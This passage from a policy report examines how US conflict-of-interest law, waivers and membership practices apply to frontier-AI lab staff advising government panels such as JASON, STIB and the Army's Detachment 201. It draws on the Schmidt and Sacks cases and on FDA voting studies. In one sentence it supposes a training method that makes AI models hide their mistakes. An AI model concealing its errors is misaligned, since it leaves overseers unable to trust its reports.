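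If the adviser's lab hadn't bid, it might still be affected, since the winner would gain a competitive advantage over it. In a similar example in the regulation, a committee reviews a new cancer drug that would compete with the only similar drug on the market. A member with $20,000 of shares in the existing drug's maker may take part because the limit is $25,000 for companies that aren't parties to the matter. The adviser, with $2 million, would still need a waiver.

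The second task is to recommend testing rules for all frontier developers. This is a particular matter because the developers are a small, identifiable class. The rules would predictably cost them money. The adviser's holding is 80 times the $25,000 limit for one company, and the exemption for outside jobs wouldn't help even if the adviser still worked at the lab. On an advisory committee, the adviser could take part with a (b)(3) waiver. If the agency instead wanted basic rules for every organisation that uses AI, the matter might be too broad for section 208, as safety rules for all employers are.

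The third task is to survey the risks of losing control of AI systems in general. The adviser can probably do this without an exemption or a waiver, since the subject concerns society at large. The panel could cite tests of the lab's models as evidence. But if the panel considered whether the Pentagon should stop using a certain lab's model, the adviser would have to leave the discussion.

The adviser can therefore work on the general survey, which an academic may be just as qualified to do, but not on the comparison, where lab experience would help most.

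The limits are also a poor guide to how much money is at stake. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, the adviser's $2 million holding is two millionths of it, and a contract that earned the lab $100 million in profit would be worth about $200 to the adviser. A testing rule that cut the lab's value by 1% would cost the adviser $20,000. The regulation sets a lower limit for contracts than for industry-wide rules, even though this adviser has a hundred times as much at stake in the rule. An official considering a (b)(1) waiver can take these sums into account and might reasonably find the interest in the contract insubstantial. The public might be harder to persuade if it learned that someone with $2 million in a company had helped choose it for a contract.

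### Contractors, consultants and reserve officers

Much of this depends on the legal form an agency chooses.

| Adviser | Does section 208 apply? | Job exemption and (b)(3) waiver | (b)(1) waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIB's outside members | Yes | Available | Available |
| Individual consultant appointed by an agency | Yes | Not available | Available |
| Reserve officer on active duty | Yes | Not available | Available |
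| JASON member paid through MITRE | No | Not needed | Not needed |

Section 208 covers the government's own officers and employees, and JASON's members are neither. A JASON member with $2 million in lab shares could therefore recommend testing rules for the whole industry without breaking section 208. However, an agency can't avoid the law simply by calling someone a contractor, because a consultant whom officials supervise like staff may legally be an employee.

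Procurement rules cover part of the gap. A contractor has to screen staff who help an agency buy things, for example by writing requirements or judging bids, and keep them off work in which they have a personal conflict. These rules would probably apply to comparing two labs' models for a contract, but probably not to studying whether an alignment method works.

Other procurement rules cover the contractor's own conflicts of interest. They are meant to stop a company from evaluating its own products, writing specifications for a contract it then bids on, or exploiting confidential information about competitors. MITRE doesn't sell frontier models, so it has few such conflicts. These rules would matter more if an agency hired a lab to run its panel.

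For most JASON studies, MITRE, the group's leaders and the sponsor would decide what to do about a member who owns lab shares. They could require disclosure and recusal at least as strictly as the government does. Their flexibility would make it easier to recruit from the labs. But a member who ignored a conflict would not face prosecution under section 208, and the public would have no waiver to request. A sponsor that wanted JASON's advice on frontier models might do well to write its own conflict rules into the contract.

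Reserve officers have less freedom than JASON members. The law classes them as special government employees when they are on active duty solely for training, and as regular officers if they volunteer for more than 130 days. Section 208 applies in both cases. The army has commissioned technology executives as part-time officers in a unit called Detachment 201, but their commissions don't give them the exemptions that advisory committee members receive. Under long-standing Pentagon ethics rules, commanders are also not supposed to give reservists duties that could hand their civilian employers an unfair advantage.

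A reserve commission is therefore a bad way to get an active lab employee's advice on buying or regulating AI. But it could suit a researcher who trains officers to recognise a model's mistakes, since teaching general skills is unlikely to count as a particular matter.

### What the money rules miss

The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains that conflict-of-interest law mostly concerns existing assets and relationships, with only limited rules about past jobs. An adviser who has sold every share may still favour a former employer. They may have spent years there, have close friends on the staff, and believe that its models are the safest. An adviser who resigned in protest may instead be biased against the company.

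One of those limited rules applies for a year after an adviser leaves an employer. During that year, the adviser should stay out of a matter in which the former employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the adviser's impartiality, unless the agency authorises participation. After that, the adviser may judge the former employer's products. The restriction also doesn't cover work on industry-wide rules.

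Future jobs are also difficult to police. The standards of conduct reproduced by CustomsMobile require recusal from matters that would affect a company with which the adviser is seeking work, but an adviser who only hopes to return to a lab in two years has nothing to report. After leaving the panel, the adviser may legally take a job at the lab, but may not represent it to the government on the same contract or other specific matter. In a field with so few employers, an adviser could hardly promise never to work for a company the panel had assessed. An adviser could soften a report more out of reluctance to annoy potential employers than because of a few thousand dollars of shares.

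### Confidentiality and rivals' secrets

A confidentiality agreement may make a lab researcher's advice less useful than the agency expects. The researcher has almost certainly promised not to disclose the lab's unpublished work, and neither getting a security clearance nor leaving the company cancels that promise.

Federal trade-secret law protects people who tell officials in confidence about suspected lawbreaking, but it gives no similar protection to people answering an agency's technical question. A panel member who knew that a training method made models hide their mistakes might be sued for explaining how the lab found out.

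Equity can make people even more cautious. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and its terms allowed it to cancel their vested equity if they refused. The company dropped the practice after it became public and said it had never cancelled anyone's equity. Because equity can carry such terms, an agency should ask candidates about their agreements with the lab as well as how many shares they hold.

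The agency can ask the lab to release the adviser from the confidentiality agreement for a classified study, or it can require the lab to hand over the information as a condition of a contract. The adviser can then help interpret the documents, and can often suggest what to request without revealing a former employer's results.

The opposite problem arises when a current lab employee sees a rival's secrets. Suppose an agency asked a panel to review how OpenAI's unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and one member worked at Anthropic, which had separately found such weaknesses. Federal employees can't use non-public government information for private gain, and they commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. These rules could stop the member from copying a document or describing it to colleagues, but the member would still remember which approach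 had worked, and even an honest researcher might save months by not trying one that had failed.

OpenAI might then show the panel only what the law required. A panel with a current employee from one lab could learn less about the other labs than a panel of academics would. Excusing each lab's employees from sessions about their competitors would help, although a small panel might have too few people left for some of those sessions.

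Advisory committees also have to meet requirements as a group. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study from an agency that advises on government procedure, quotes the requirement for a "fairly balanced" range of views. The law is also meant to protect a committee from inappropriate influence by special interests or by the authority that appoints it. A ten-person panel with eight members from frontier labs could breach these requirements even if every member had a waiver.

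### Candidates A and D

Candidate A works at a frontier lab and owns equity in it. As a member of STIB, A could join a general survey of loss-of-control risks. A's job alone would usually not bar A from working on industry-wide rules, but A's equity would. Either the job or the equity would disqualify A from any matter specifically involving the lab.

Selling shares would help A only a little, because A would still have any unvested equity, and the lab's own interests would count as A's for as long as A works there. The best legal route would be a (b)(3) waiver limited to industry-wide matters, with recusal from anything that concerned A's lab or disclosed a rival's secrets. An agency could justify this if A had rare experience training the newest models. But A is an alignment researcher, so the agency would have to explain why it couldn't use someone from a university or nonprofit instead.

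If A left the lab, most of these conflicts would become manageable, but A would also stop learning about new models. JASON could offer A a place without a waiver, but its leaders would have to decide whether sponsors would believe a frontier AI study that a lab employee helped write.

Candidate D has left a lab and owns only vested shares, so D can end the financial conflict by selling them all. If the lab is Anthropic, D may have to wait before selling the whole holding, but could sell in stages during the eight months or so that a first Top Secret clearance takes on average. If the lab is OpenAI, D might depend on the company to arrange a sale or list its shares. D couldn't use the exemptions for small holdings in the meantime.

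The year in which D's impartiality towards the old employer is in question would also run during the wait. If D left in October 2026 and received a clearance in August 2027, only two months of it would remain. D should avoid any special leaving payment. If a lab knows that someone is being considered for a government post and gives them more than $10,000 outside its normal pay and benefits, that person generally can't work on matters involving the lab for two years. An offer to speed up the vesting of D's shares could count.

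Once D had sold the shares and the year was over, D could advise on all three kinds of question, including a contract for the old lab's model. D would owe the tax and miss any later rise in the share price. The agency would get an adviser who had no financial stake in the result, but whose inside knowledge was at least a year old and partly covered by a confidentiality agreement.

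## What happened when industry insiders became government advisers

Candidate D would have to sell lab shares before advising on a former employer's models. The best-known industry insiders who have advised the US government on AI gave up much less. Critics attacked their independence, but nobody appears to have shown that an adviser's holdings changed any particular advice. Better evidence comes from drug regulation, where researchers have compared thousands of votes by advisers with their financial ties. Advisers with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were somewhat more likely to vote for it.

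### Detachment 201

Detachment 201 is an Army Reserve unit in which technology executives advise senior officers part-time. The Army swore in four members in June 2025 (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025) and three more a year later (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026). All seven became lieutenant colonels.

| Joined | Member | Position at the time |
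|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| June 2025 | Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| June 2025 | Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; former chief research officer, OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
| June 2026 | Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
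| June 2026 | Serkan Piantino | Co-founder of Facebook's AI research arm; formerly at Reddit |

McGrew ran research at OpenAI until late 2024, so the army has recruited at least one person with the experience a cleared AI panel would want. Members have to serve only 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* (2026).

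Several members had a lot of money at stake. Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options, and Palantir has won an $823 million army contract for intelligence analysis. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the first ceremony. Shortly before the ceremony, Meta announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to pursue military contracts.

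The army's account of the safeguards has changed. In June 2025 a spokesman promised "firewalls" and said Detachment 201's work would not revolve around big purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). Another spokesman said the members were "not making acquisition decisions". But *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com report, said the four executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon and that there was virtually no systematic oversight of their conflicts of interest.

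A year later the army described much stricter rules. Its spokesman said members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Members file a confidential financial disclosure, army lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from selecting vendors.

The two accounts may describe different roles, since an executive could keep selling to the Pentagon as a civilian while avoiding related work in uniform. The army may also have tightened its rules after the criticism. Either way, section 208 already covered reserve officers, so they had to recuse themselves while on duty.

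Keeping members away from vendor selection removes only part of the conflict of interest. The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* reported at the launch that the executives would advise the army on acquiring more commercial technology. An adviser who convinces a general that the army needs better data analysis could help Palantir without seeing a bid.

The army credits the first four with influencing its work on munitions supply chains, investment in its own factories, autonomous systems and defences against drones. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that they had also helped place software developers in operational units and apply ideas from self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. The army has published few details, so it is hard to judge how much difference they made. It also hasn't said who worked on what, so outsiders can't tell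 whether Sankar, whose company sells data analysis, advised on the analysis of munitions data.

Miller's description of the limits on Sankar suggests that he did not. Miller said Sankar can't deal with any AI programme in his reserve role, but has been "very helpful on talent management". If so, the safeguard probably worked, but it also kept the army from asking the technology chief of one of its main AI suppliers about AI, the subject that accounted for most of his value as a recruit.

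The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the army's appointments of technologists broke conflict-of-interest law. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides Military.com spoke to in 2025 strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all had concerns about how the army had done it. Several officials warned that future contracts with the appointees' companies could look like favouritism even if the companies won them fairly.

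### Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led two advisory bodies while he invested in AI companies. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, since merged into STIB, from 2016 to 2020. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence until it expired in autumn 2021. Congress had set up the commission to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security.

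In a CNBC investigation, *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*, Javers (2022) reported that Schmidt had not publicly disclosed his investments in AI start-ups during that time. Five months after his appointment to the commission, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight, according to Fudzilla's summary of the investigation. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule. Senator Warren's office (2022) cited reports that several companies in his portfolio had won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts.

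The commission recommended a large increase in federal spending on AI, which would presumably benefit almost anyone invested in AI companies. Advice that general may fall outside section 208, so Schmidt could have had a good deal to gain from it without having a legal conflict of interest. But many people with no AI investments also wanted more spending, so the recommendation isn't evidence that his investments influenced him.

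Schmidt had simple ways to reduce the suspicion. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CNBC that Schmidt could have published his investments, released his full disclosure report, or stopped investing in AI while he was chairman (Newsio carries the interview). Shaub also said it was "extremely important" to have experts in government.

The commission had a lot of influence, and Congress turned some of its proposals into law. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's general counsel until 2020, said that government reports usually sit on a shelf but that this one didn't, partly "because of who wrote it". The authors included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, but EPIC, a privacy group, complained that these companies regularly compete for defence contracts.

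CNBC's investigation and Warren's letter came out about a year after the commission closed. By then its proposals had had their effect, though Warren argued that the lack of disclosure cast doubt on the usefulness of both bodies' recommendations. A permanent panel would still be operating when such a story appeared.

### David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee, but he helped make policy instead of sitting on a panel.

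Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. It is hard to judge his stake from that number, since most technology companies now have some tie to AI and the investments could be large or small.

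The White House gave David Sacks two conflict waivers. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reports that the first, in March 2025, covered industry-wide matters affecting digital assets. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* reports that the second, in June, covered his AI holdings. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that they were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis.

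Outsiders couldn't easily check whether she was right. According to a letter the Senate Banking Committee posted, nobody could verify the facts in the March waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. In September, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked whether he had served more days than his temporary post allowed.

His title may have helped his firm regardless of the advice he gave. When the AI start-up Vultron announced that it had raised $22 million, it named Craft as an investor and described the firm as co-founded by the White House's AI adviser. A conflict waiver does little about this possible benefit, because it deals with how an adviser's investments might affect the advice.

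### The Commission on Strategic Forces

Conflict waivers also came up in 1983, when President Reagan asked a bipartisan commission how to modernise US nuclear forces and where to base the new land-based MX missile. Its members and senior counsellors included two former secretaries of state and four former secretaries of defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* (1983). People with such careers often had links to defence contractors.

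Sixteen days after Reagan announced the commission, Justice Department lawyers explained how to handle its members' conflicts of interest. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws* (1983) treats the members as special government employees who needed waivers under section 208. The president's counsel could grant a waiver, but could consider the government's need for the member only "with caution". Congress had not yet created the advisory-committee waiver that depends on such a need.

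The lawyers' opinion shows that the government has long been willing to consider waivers for a panel on highly classified weapons. It doesn't identify who received a waiver or what they owned, so the case can't show whether members with conflicts of interest gave different advice.

In April, Reagan endorsed the commission's recommendations, which included deploying the MX and designing a smaller missile with a single warhead. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the report a "shrewdly crafted political package" that did little more than justify buying the MX. The air force eventually deployed 50 MX missiles.

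### How drug advisers vote

None of these cases can show what an adviser would have recommended without the money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a much better test. Its committees of outside doctors and scientists vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, and researchers can compare each vote with the member's declared interests. Most standing members are special government employees subject to section 208, like STIB's outside members.

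The early studies found little effect. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, which Peter Lurie and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2006, covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they found only a weak relationship between some types of conflict and votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members wouldn't have changed the committees' decisions. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter rules, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect. A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship between conflicts and votes.

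The next and largest analysis, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors, and compared both groups with members who had no ties. Her results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For a given odds ratio, the change in the chance of a yes vote depends on how likely that vote was to begin with.

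| Member's tie | Odds ratio for voting with the sponsor | If an untied member has a 50% chance of doing so | If an untied member has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 78% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% | 73% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 92% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the sponsor were moderately more likely to vote in its favour, and that those who sat on the sponsor's advisory board were far more likely to. Owning shares only in the sponsor also raised the odds of a favourable vote.

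It isn't clear how much of this the money caused. Companies may invite doctors who already like their drugs to join their advisory boards, and those doctors might have voted the same way without being paid. But FDA officials had already recused some people with conflicts, so the data may leave out the members whom money would have swayed most.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) complicates the earlier result. It found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a significant negative link under a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their financial interests did.

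Medicine as a whole shows a similar modest pattern. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of several kinds of medical advice. The version in the *British Medical Journal*, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reported that across 21 studies, favourable recommendations were 26% more likely where there were financial conflicts, with a plausible range of 9% to 44%. The reviewers warned that other differences between the groups with and without conflicts might explain part of the gap.

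One member's vote rarely changes a committee's decision. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that Golec and Cooper found in an earlier paper that conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes. To see why, suppose eleven members decide by majority, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If an industry tie raises one member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the chance of a yes majority rises by only two or three percentage points, because the other ten split evenly only a quarter of the time. If all eleven members had the same tie, the chance of a yes majority would rise from 50% to about 75%.

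### How far the findings apply to a classified AI panel

Pham-Kanter associated bias with financial ties to a single company, which is the type of tie most lab employees have. An AI researcher usually works for one lab and owns its shares, whereas a heart specialist may consult for several drug companies at once.

Ties to several labs might not be much better than ties to one. A drug's approval may reduce its competitors' sales, so a panel member with a stake in both the drug and a competitor could both gain and lose from it. The same would be true of a member with shares in two AI labs if the panel compared those labs' models. But a strict testing rule would cost every lab money, so each lab in which a member held shares would give them another reason to oppose it. Filling a panel with people from rival labs would protect it against favouritism towards one company, but not against bias from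 an interest they all share.

The amounts also differ enormously. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) found that the median financial interest of members with waivers was $14,500 in a sample of FDA meetings. An adviser with $2 million in lab shares has about 140 times as much at stake. The voting studies can't show how people behave with that much money involved, but there is little reason to expect larger stakes to make them less biased.

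The calculation about majorities also leaves out how classified panels work. JASON answers a sponsor's question with a written report, so a member's influence depends on what the group discusses and who drafts the text. On a five-person study, the only member who had trained a frontier model could easily persuade the other four, so that member's bias might do far more damage than a single biased vote.

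Secrecy could reduce or worsen the bias. FDA members vote openly, and since 2007 they have voted simultaneously, according to Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. Before that, during most of the period Pham-Kanter studied, members voted orally and could hear and perhaps follow earlier votes. The agency must also publish any financial waiver, with the nature and size of the interest, at least 15 days before the meeting, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). If public attention restrains FDA members, people on a secret panel would have less reason to hold back. But a lab employee might find it easier to criticise their employer's model if the employer never found out.

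Judging by the drug studies, an adviser's exclusive financial tie to a company probably shifts their advice somewhat in its favour. For a lab shareholder on a small classified panel, the shift could be larger than the average in those studies.

### Whether a panel without insiders knows too little

Supporters of including insiders argue that the best-informed people nearly always have ties to the industry. Ackerley and colleagues call this the "shared pool dilemma", a term they took from earlier research. They scored 124 FDA committee members at 16 meetings on an index of publications, citations and years of experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and those without averaged 0.31.

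Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 people with strong enough records, but many would probably have needed waivers too, and nobody asked whether any of them would serve. They concluded that it was "speculative" whether the FDA could assemble panels without conflicts, and that trying to would be slow and expensive.

A 2007 law capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, and Congress removed the cap in 2012. Cooper and Golec found that the law effectively excluded conflicted members and caused a sharp drop in the committees' average expertise. Votes for approval went up, whereas one would expect them to go down if conflicted members had been pushing drugs through. Less expert members may have been worse at spotting a drug's problems, or more willing to defer to the company. This is the best evidence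 that excluding insiders can make advice worse, though it comes from one change in the law and depends on how one measures expertise.

Still, the FDA now manages with very few conflict-of-interest waivers. Between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants received one each year from fiscal year 2015 to 2024, according to GAO. For its 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs between 2018 and 2025, the agency issued 496 invitations, recused members 15 times and granted one waiver. The member who received it owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies, less than 5% of their investments outside property. But medicine has far more senior experts than AI safety does, so the FDA can be choosier than an agency looking for people who have trained frontier models.

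The expertise index would also fail to measure most of what lab insiders know. A professor with many citations would outscore a lab engineer who has published nothing but has trained three frontier models. FDA committees can review a company's trial data even if no member has worked for the company, but an AI panel without insiders might not know which records to request. Excluding insiders is therefore probably a greater loss in AI than in medicine.

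### Whether a panel with insiders is believed

Opponents reply that a panel nobody trusts is of little use, however much its members know. The reactions to Detachment 201, Schmidt and Sacks are evidence that insiders attract suspicion even when they follow the rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust. These representatives don't vote, so he was willing to give up their knowledge mainly to improve the committees' reputation.

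This evidence is weaker than it looks. Senators and watchdog groups have reasons to criticise an administration's advisers, and their complaints don't measure how many people stopped believing the advice. Schmidt's commission included industry executives and was influential, perhaps because of them. No study seems to compare how officials treat the same advice from panels with and without insiders.

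Most people will never read a classified panel's reports, so the panel chiefly needs the trust of its sponsor and of the members of Congress who oversee the sponsor. They can learn about panelists' interests in private, but they may also be the people most worried about industry influence. Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn in the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI* that industry leaders are gaining a bigger role in buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a stake, while the Pentagon has cut back its own testing of major weapons. An agency that can't check a panel's advice has to rely more on the advisers' good faith. But a panel that insists on independence can lose a sponsor, as JASON did when it refused industry nominees in 2001–02.

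Keeping lab employees off a panel wouldn't remove every tie to the labs. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the FDA committee members who speak for patients and consumers. At 38% of the 234 meetings studied, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had taken money from the company whose drug was under review, and the committees often didn't disclose the connection. The study didn't test whether these ties affected votes.

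An AI safety nonprofit could have similar ties if a lab, or a donor with lab shares, paid for much of its work. Candidate C, who works for a nonprofit, could then be reluctant to upset the people who fund C's salary, even if C owns no shares. A sponsor that asked only about shareholdings wouldn't learn about these ties.

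## How existing advisory groups choose members, and who they are

JASON's leaders choose its members, mostly from universities. The defence secretary's office appoints STIB's members and approves appointments to a similar board for the Air Force. By July 2026 the Pentagon had named 47 people to those two boards, and none of them appears to have done research on frontier models.

### How JASON picks its members

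Finkbeiner explains that people can join JASON only if its leaders invite them. The leaders look for outstanding scientists, usually with broad interests and a post at a research university.

The leaders also consider what sponsors want to study, because agencies pay for JASON's work study by study. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become head in 2011, he planned to list each member's expertise as keywords and ask regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. Sponsors can therefore influence which fields JASON recruits from without choosing the members. If the NSA and the Department of Energy both asked for interpretability, JASON's leaders would have a good reason to recruit a researcher in that field.

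JASON's way of working may favour AI researchers who do theory over those who run experiments. It accepts only specific, answerable questions and answers them with equations and arguments from first principles, though it occasionally runs experiments. AI researchers mostly have to run experiments, because nobody can yet derive from first principles how a frontier model will behave. Some also have a background in theory, such as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University.

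Members have no fixed terms and can stay as long as they like, as active members or senior advisers, unless the leaders ask them to leave. In 2011, Joyce had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median, so about half the members had probably joined by 1997. He thought it took that long to learn who the players were and how things were done. Sponsors get advisers who remember what the government tried decades ago, which is more useful for nuclear weapons than for AI models that are a few months old.

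Other groups rotate their members. Finkbeiner compares JASON with the Information Science and Technology group, which is also made up of elite academics. That group's government sponsor created it and helps choose its members, who typically leave after a few years. A cleared AI panel would benefit from that turnover, but it would have to accept more control by its sponsor.

### Size, fields and age

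The earliest of four public descriptions of JASON's membership is Dawson (2002) in *Physics Today*. The latest is a Pentagon contract notice from May 2026, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

| Year | Reported size | Who the members were |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 50 | Tenured professors from a variety of fields |
| 2011 | 30 to 40 | Mostly academics; half were physicists and 10% were women |
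| 2019 | About 65 | Half were physicists |
| 2026 | About 70 | Described only as scholars |

These counts can't all use the same definition of a member. According to 2019 reporting, 23 people had joined since 2010. Even if nobody left, adding those 23 to the top of the 2011 range gives only 63, short of 65. The 2011 figure may cover only active members and exclude senior advisers.

JASON doesn't publish a membership list, so outsiders can't count its AI specialists. It has had computer scientists since the 1980s. In January 2017 it published an unclassified study of AI for the Pentagon, a few months before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A member who worked on the study may have followed AI closely since then or returned to another field.

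People also describe JASON as an ageing group, but the evidence is anecdotal because nobody has published the members' ages. The long tenures do suggest an older membership. Someone who joined at 38 and had served for the median time would have been at least 52 in 2011. But if all 23 people who joined after 2010 were still members in 2019, they made up about a third of the group.

### How long renewal would take

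If JASON's sponsors wanted 18 of its 70 members, about a quarter, to be AI specialists, they would be recruiting for a group that two to five people were joining each year, according to the 2019 reporting. The 23 people who joined after 2010 average about two and a half a year, near the bottom of that range.

| People joining each year | Years to reach 18 if all are AI specialists | Years if half are |
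|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |

Even the middle column is optimistic, because it is based on JASON recruiting only AI experts, and no physicists or biologists, for four to nine years. JASON's work on the nuclear stockpile would suffer. The first AI recruits would also have been members for years by the time the last ones joined, so they would need to keep up their own research to be of much use.

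But JASON's leaders decide how many members to admit and could admit more. The group began in 1960 with about 20 physicists. A single study also needs fewer than 18 specialists. Five could probably work with JASON's current physicists and computer scientists to assess how a vendor's model behaves on a classified network. At its usual rate, JASON could recruit five in one to two and a half years if it admitted nobody else. Clearances would add some months, and the five would then have to do every AI study the agencies wanted.

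### A calendar and a pay rate for professors

JASON does most of its work in a summer session of about six weeks in La Jolla, California. In 2002 the session ran from mid-June to early August. In its 2026 notice, the Pentagon asks the contractor to host at least four meetings a year.

This timetable suits American professors, whose universities typically pay them for nine months and leave the summer free. The daily rate reported in 2019 was $1,200, which comes to $36,000 for thirty working days. In 2004 the rate was $850, or about $1,150 in 2019 dollars, so it had risen only slightly faster than inflation. Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that members could earn ten times as much by consulting for industry.

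A lab employee would have to take six weeks off every summer, and a rival can overtake a project in that time. The advisory pay is unlikely to make up for this, since METR's top salary is about $2,000 per working day.

Professors find it hard to attend too. JASON's early members were mostly theorists with free summers, but many later ones had laboratories to run. Some come only four days a week, skip a summer, or attend only for certain studies. Members call this problem the "sticking coefficient", a term from surface physics for how readily particles stay where they land. A professor who leads a large AI group would probably attend less reliably than most.

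JASON could offer AI researchers a shorter session, but its members think much of the group's value comes from long arguments in person. One told Finkbeiner that the work "can't be done casually". A lab engineer who came for three days could still correct a mistaken assumption about how a model was trained, but would have little say in the final report if the others spent the next five weeks arguing over it.

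### The dispute with DARPA

A sponsor has tried before to bring people from the technology industry into JASON. Late in 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had held the group's contract for many years, insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON replied that it chose its own members and that these three didn't meet its standards. DARPA officials then complained that the group was too focused on physics, Dawson reported.

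DARPA supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, and JASON needed DARPA's contract to work for other agencies. According to Finkbeiner, DARPA told JASON to accept its three candidates as members or lose both the money and the contract. JASON refused, and DARPA cancelled the contract.

JASON would have had to close if nobody had intervened. After many phone calls and emails, the defence secretary's office asked the research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, whether the group was worth keeping. The research office decided that it was and signed a new agreement on 10 May 2002, about five weeks before the summer session, keeping MITRE as the manager. The agreement ran only to the end of the year, but Steven Koonin, the physicist who chaired JASON, said there were already about 15 studies to work on.

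Both DARPA and JASON had reasonable grounds. DARPA had expanded from physics into materials and computer science by the early 1970s, and half of JASON's members were still physicists in 2011. An agency that pays nearly half of an adviser's budget can fairly ask for expertise that matches its work. But DARPA asked for three particular people. A sponsor that can name members can also name people who like its programmes, and who can't be relied on to tell it when something doesn't work. Finkbeiner sides with JASON on this point, arguing that a government that wants trustworthy advice needs an adviser independent enough "to divorce you".

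Neither Dawson nor Finkbeiner identifies the three nominees or says which standards they failed. The nominees may have been weak scientists. But every member at the time was a tenured professor, so JASON may also have undervalued people who had done their best work in companies. Undervaluing such work would exclude most of the people who have trained frontier models.

An agency that wants AI specialists in JASON would therefore do better to pay for AI studies and tell JASON's leaders what expertise it lacks than to send them names. It would also have less power to insist than DARPA appeared to have, since the 2002 rescue showed that other officials may step in. But JASON still depends on a single Pentagon contract, which was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon was looking for a university-affiliated or federally funded research centre to take on the next contract. It said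 it limited the search to such centres because the research had to be unbiased.

### How biologists got in

JASON has expanded into new fields before. It began adding scientists other than physicists after DARPA's interests broadened in the early 1970s, which caused some acrimony. By the end of the 1980s its members included oceanographers, mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists, partly because new sponsors such as the Navy had brought new questions.

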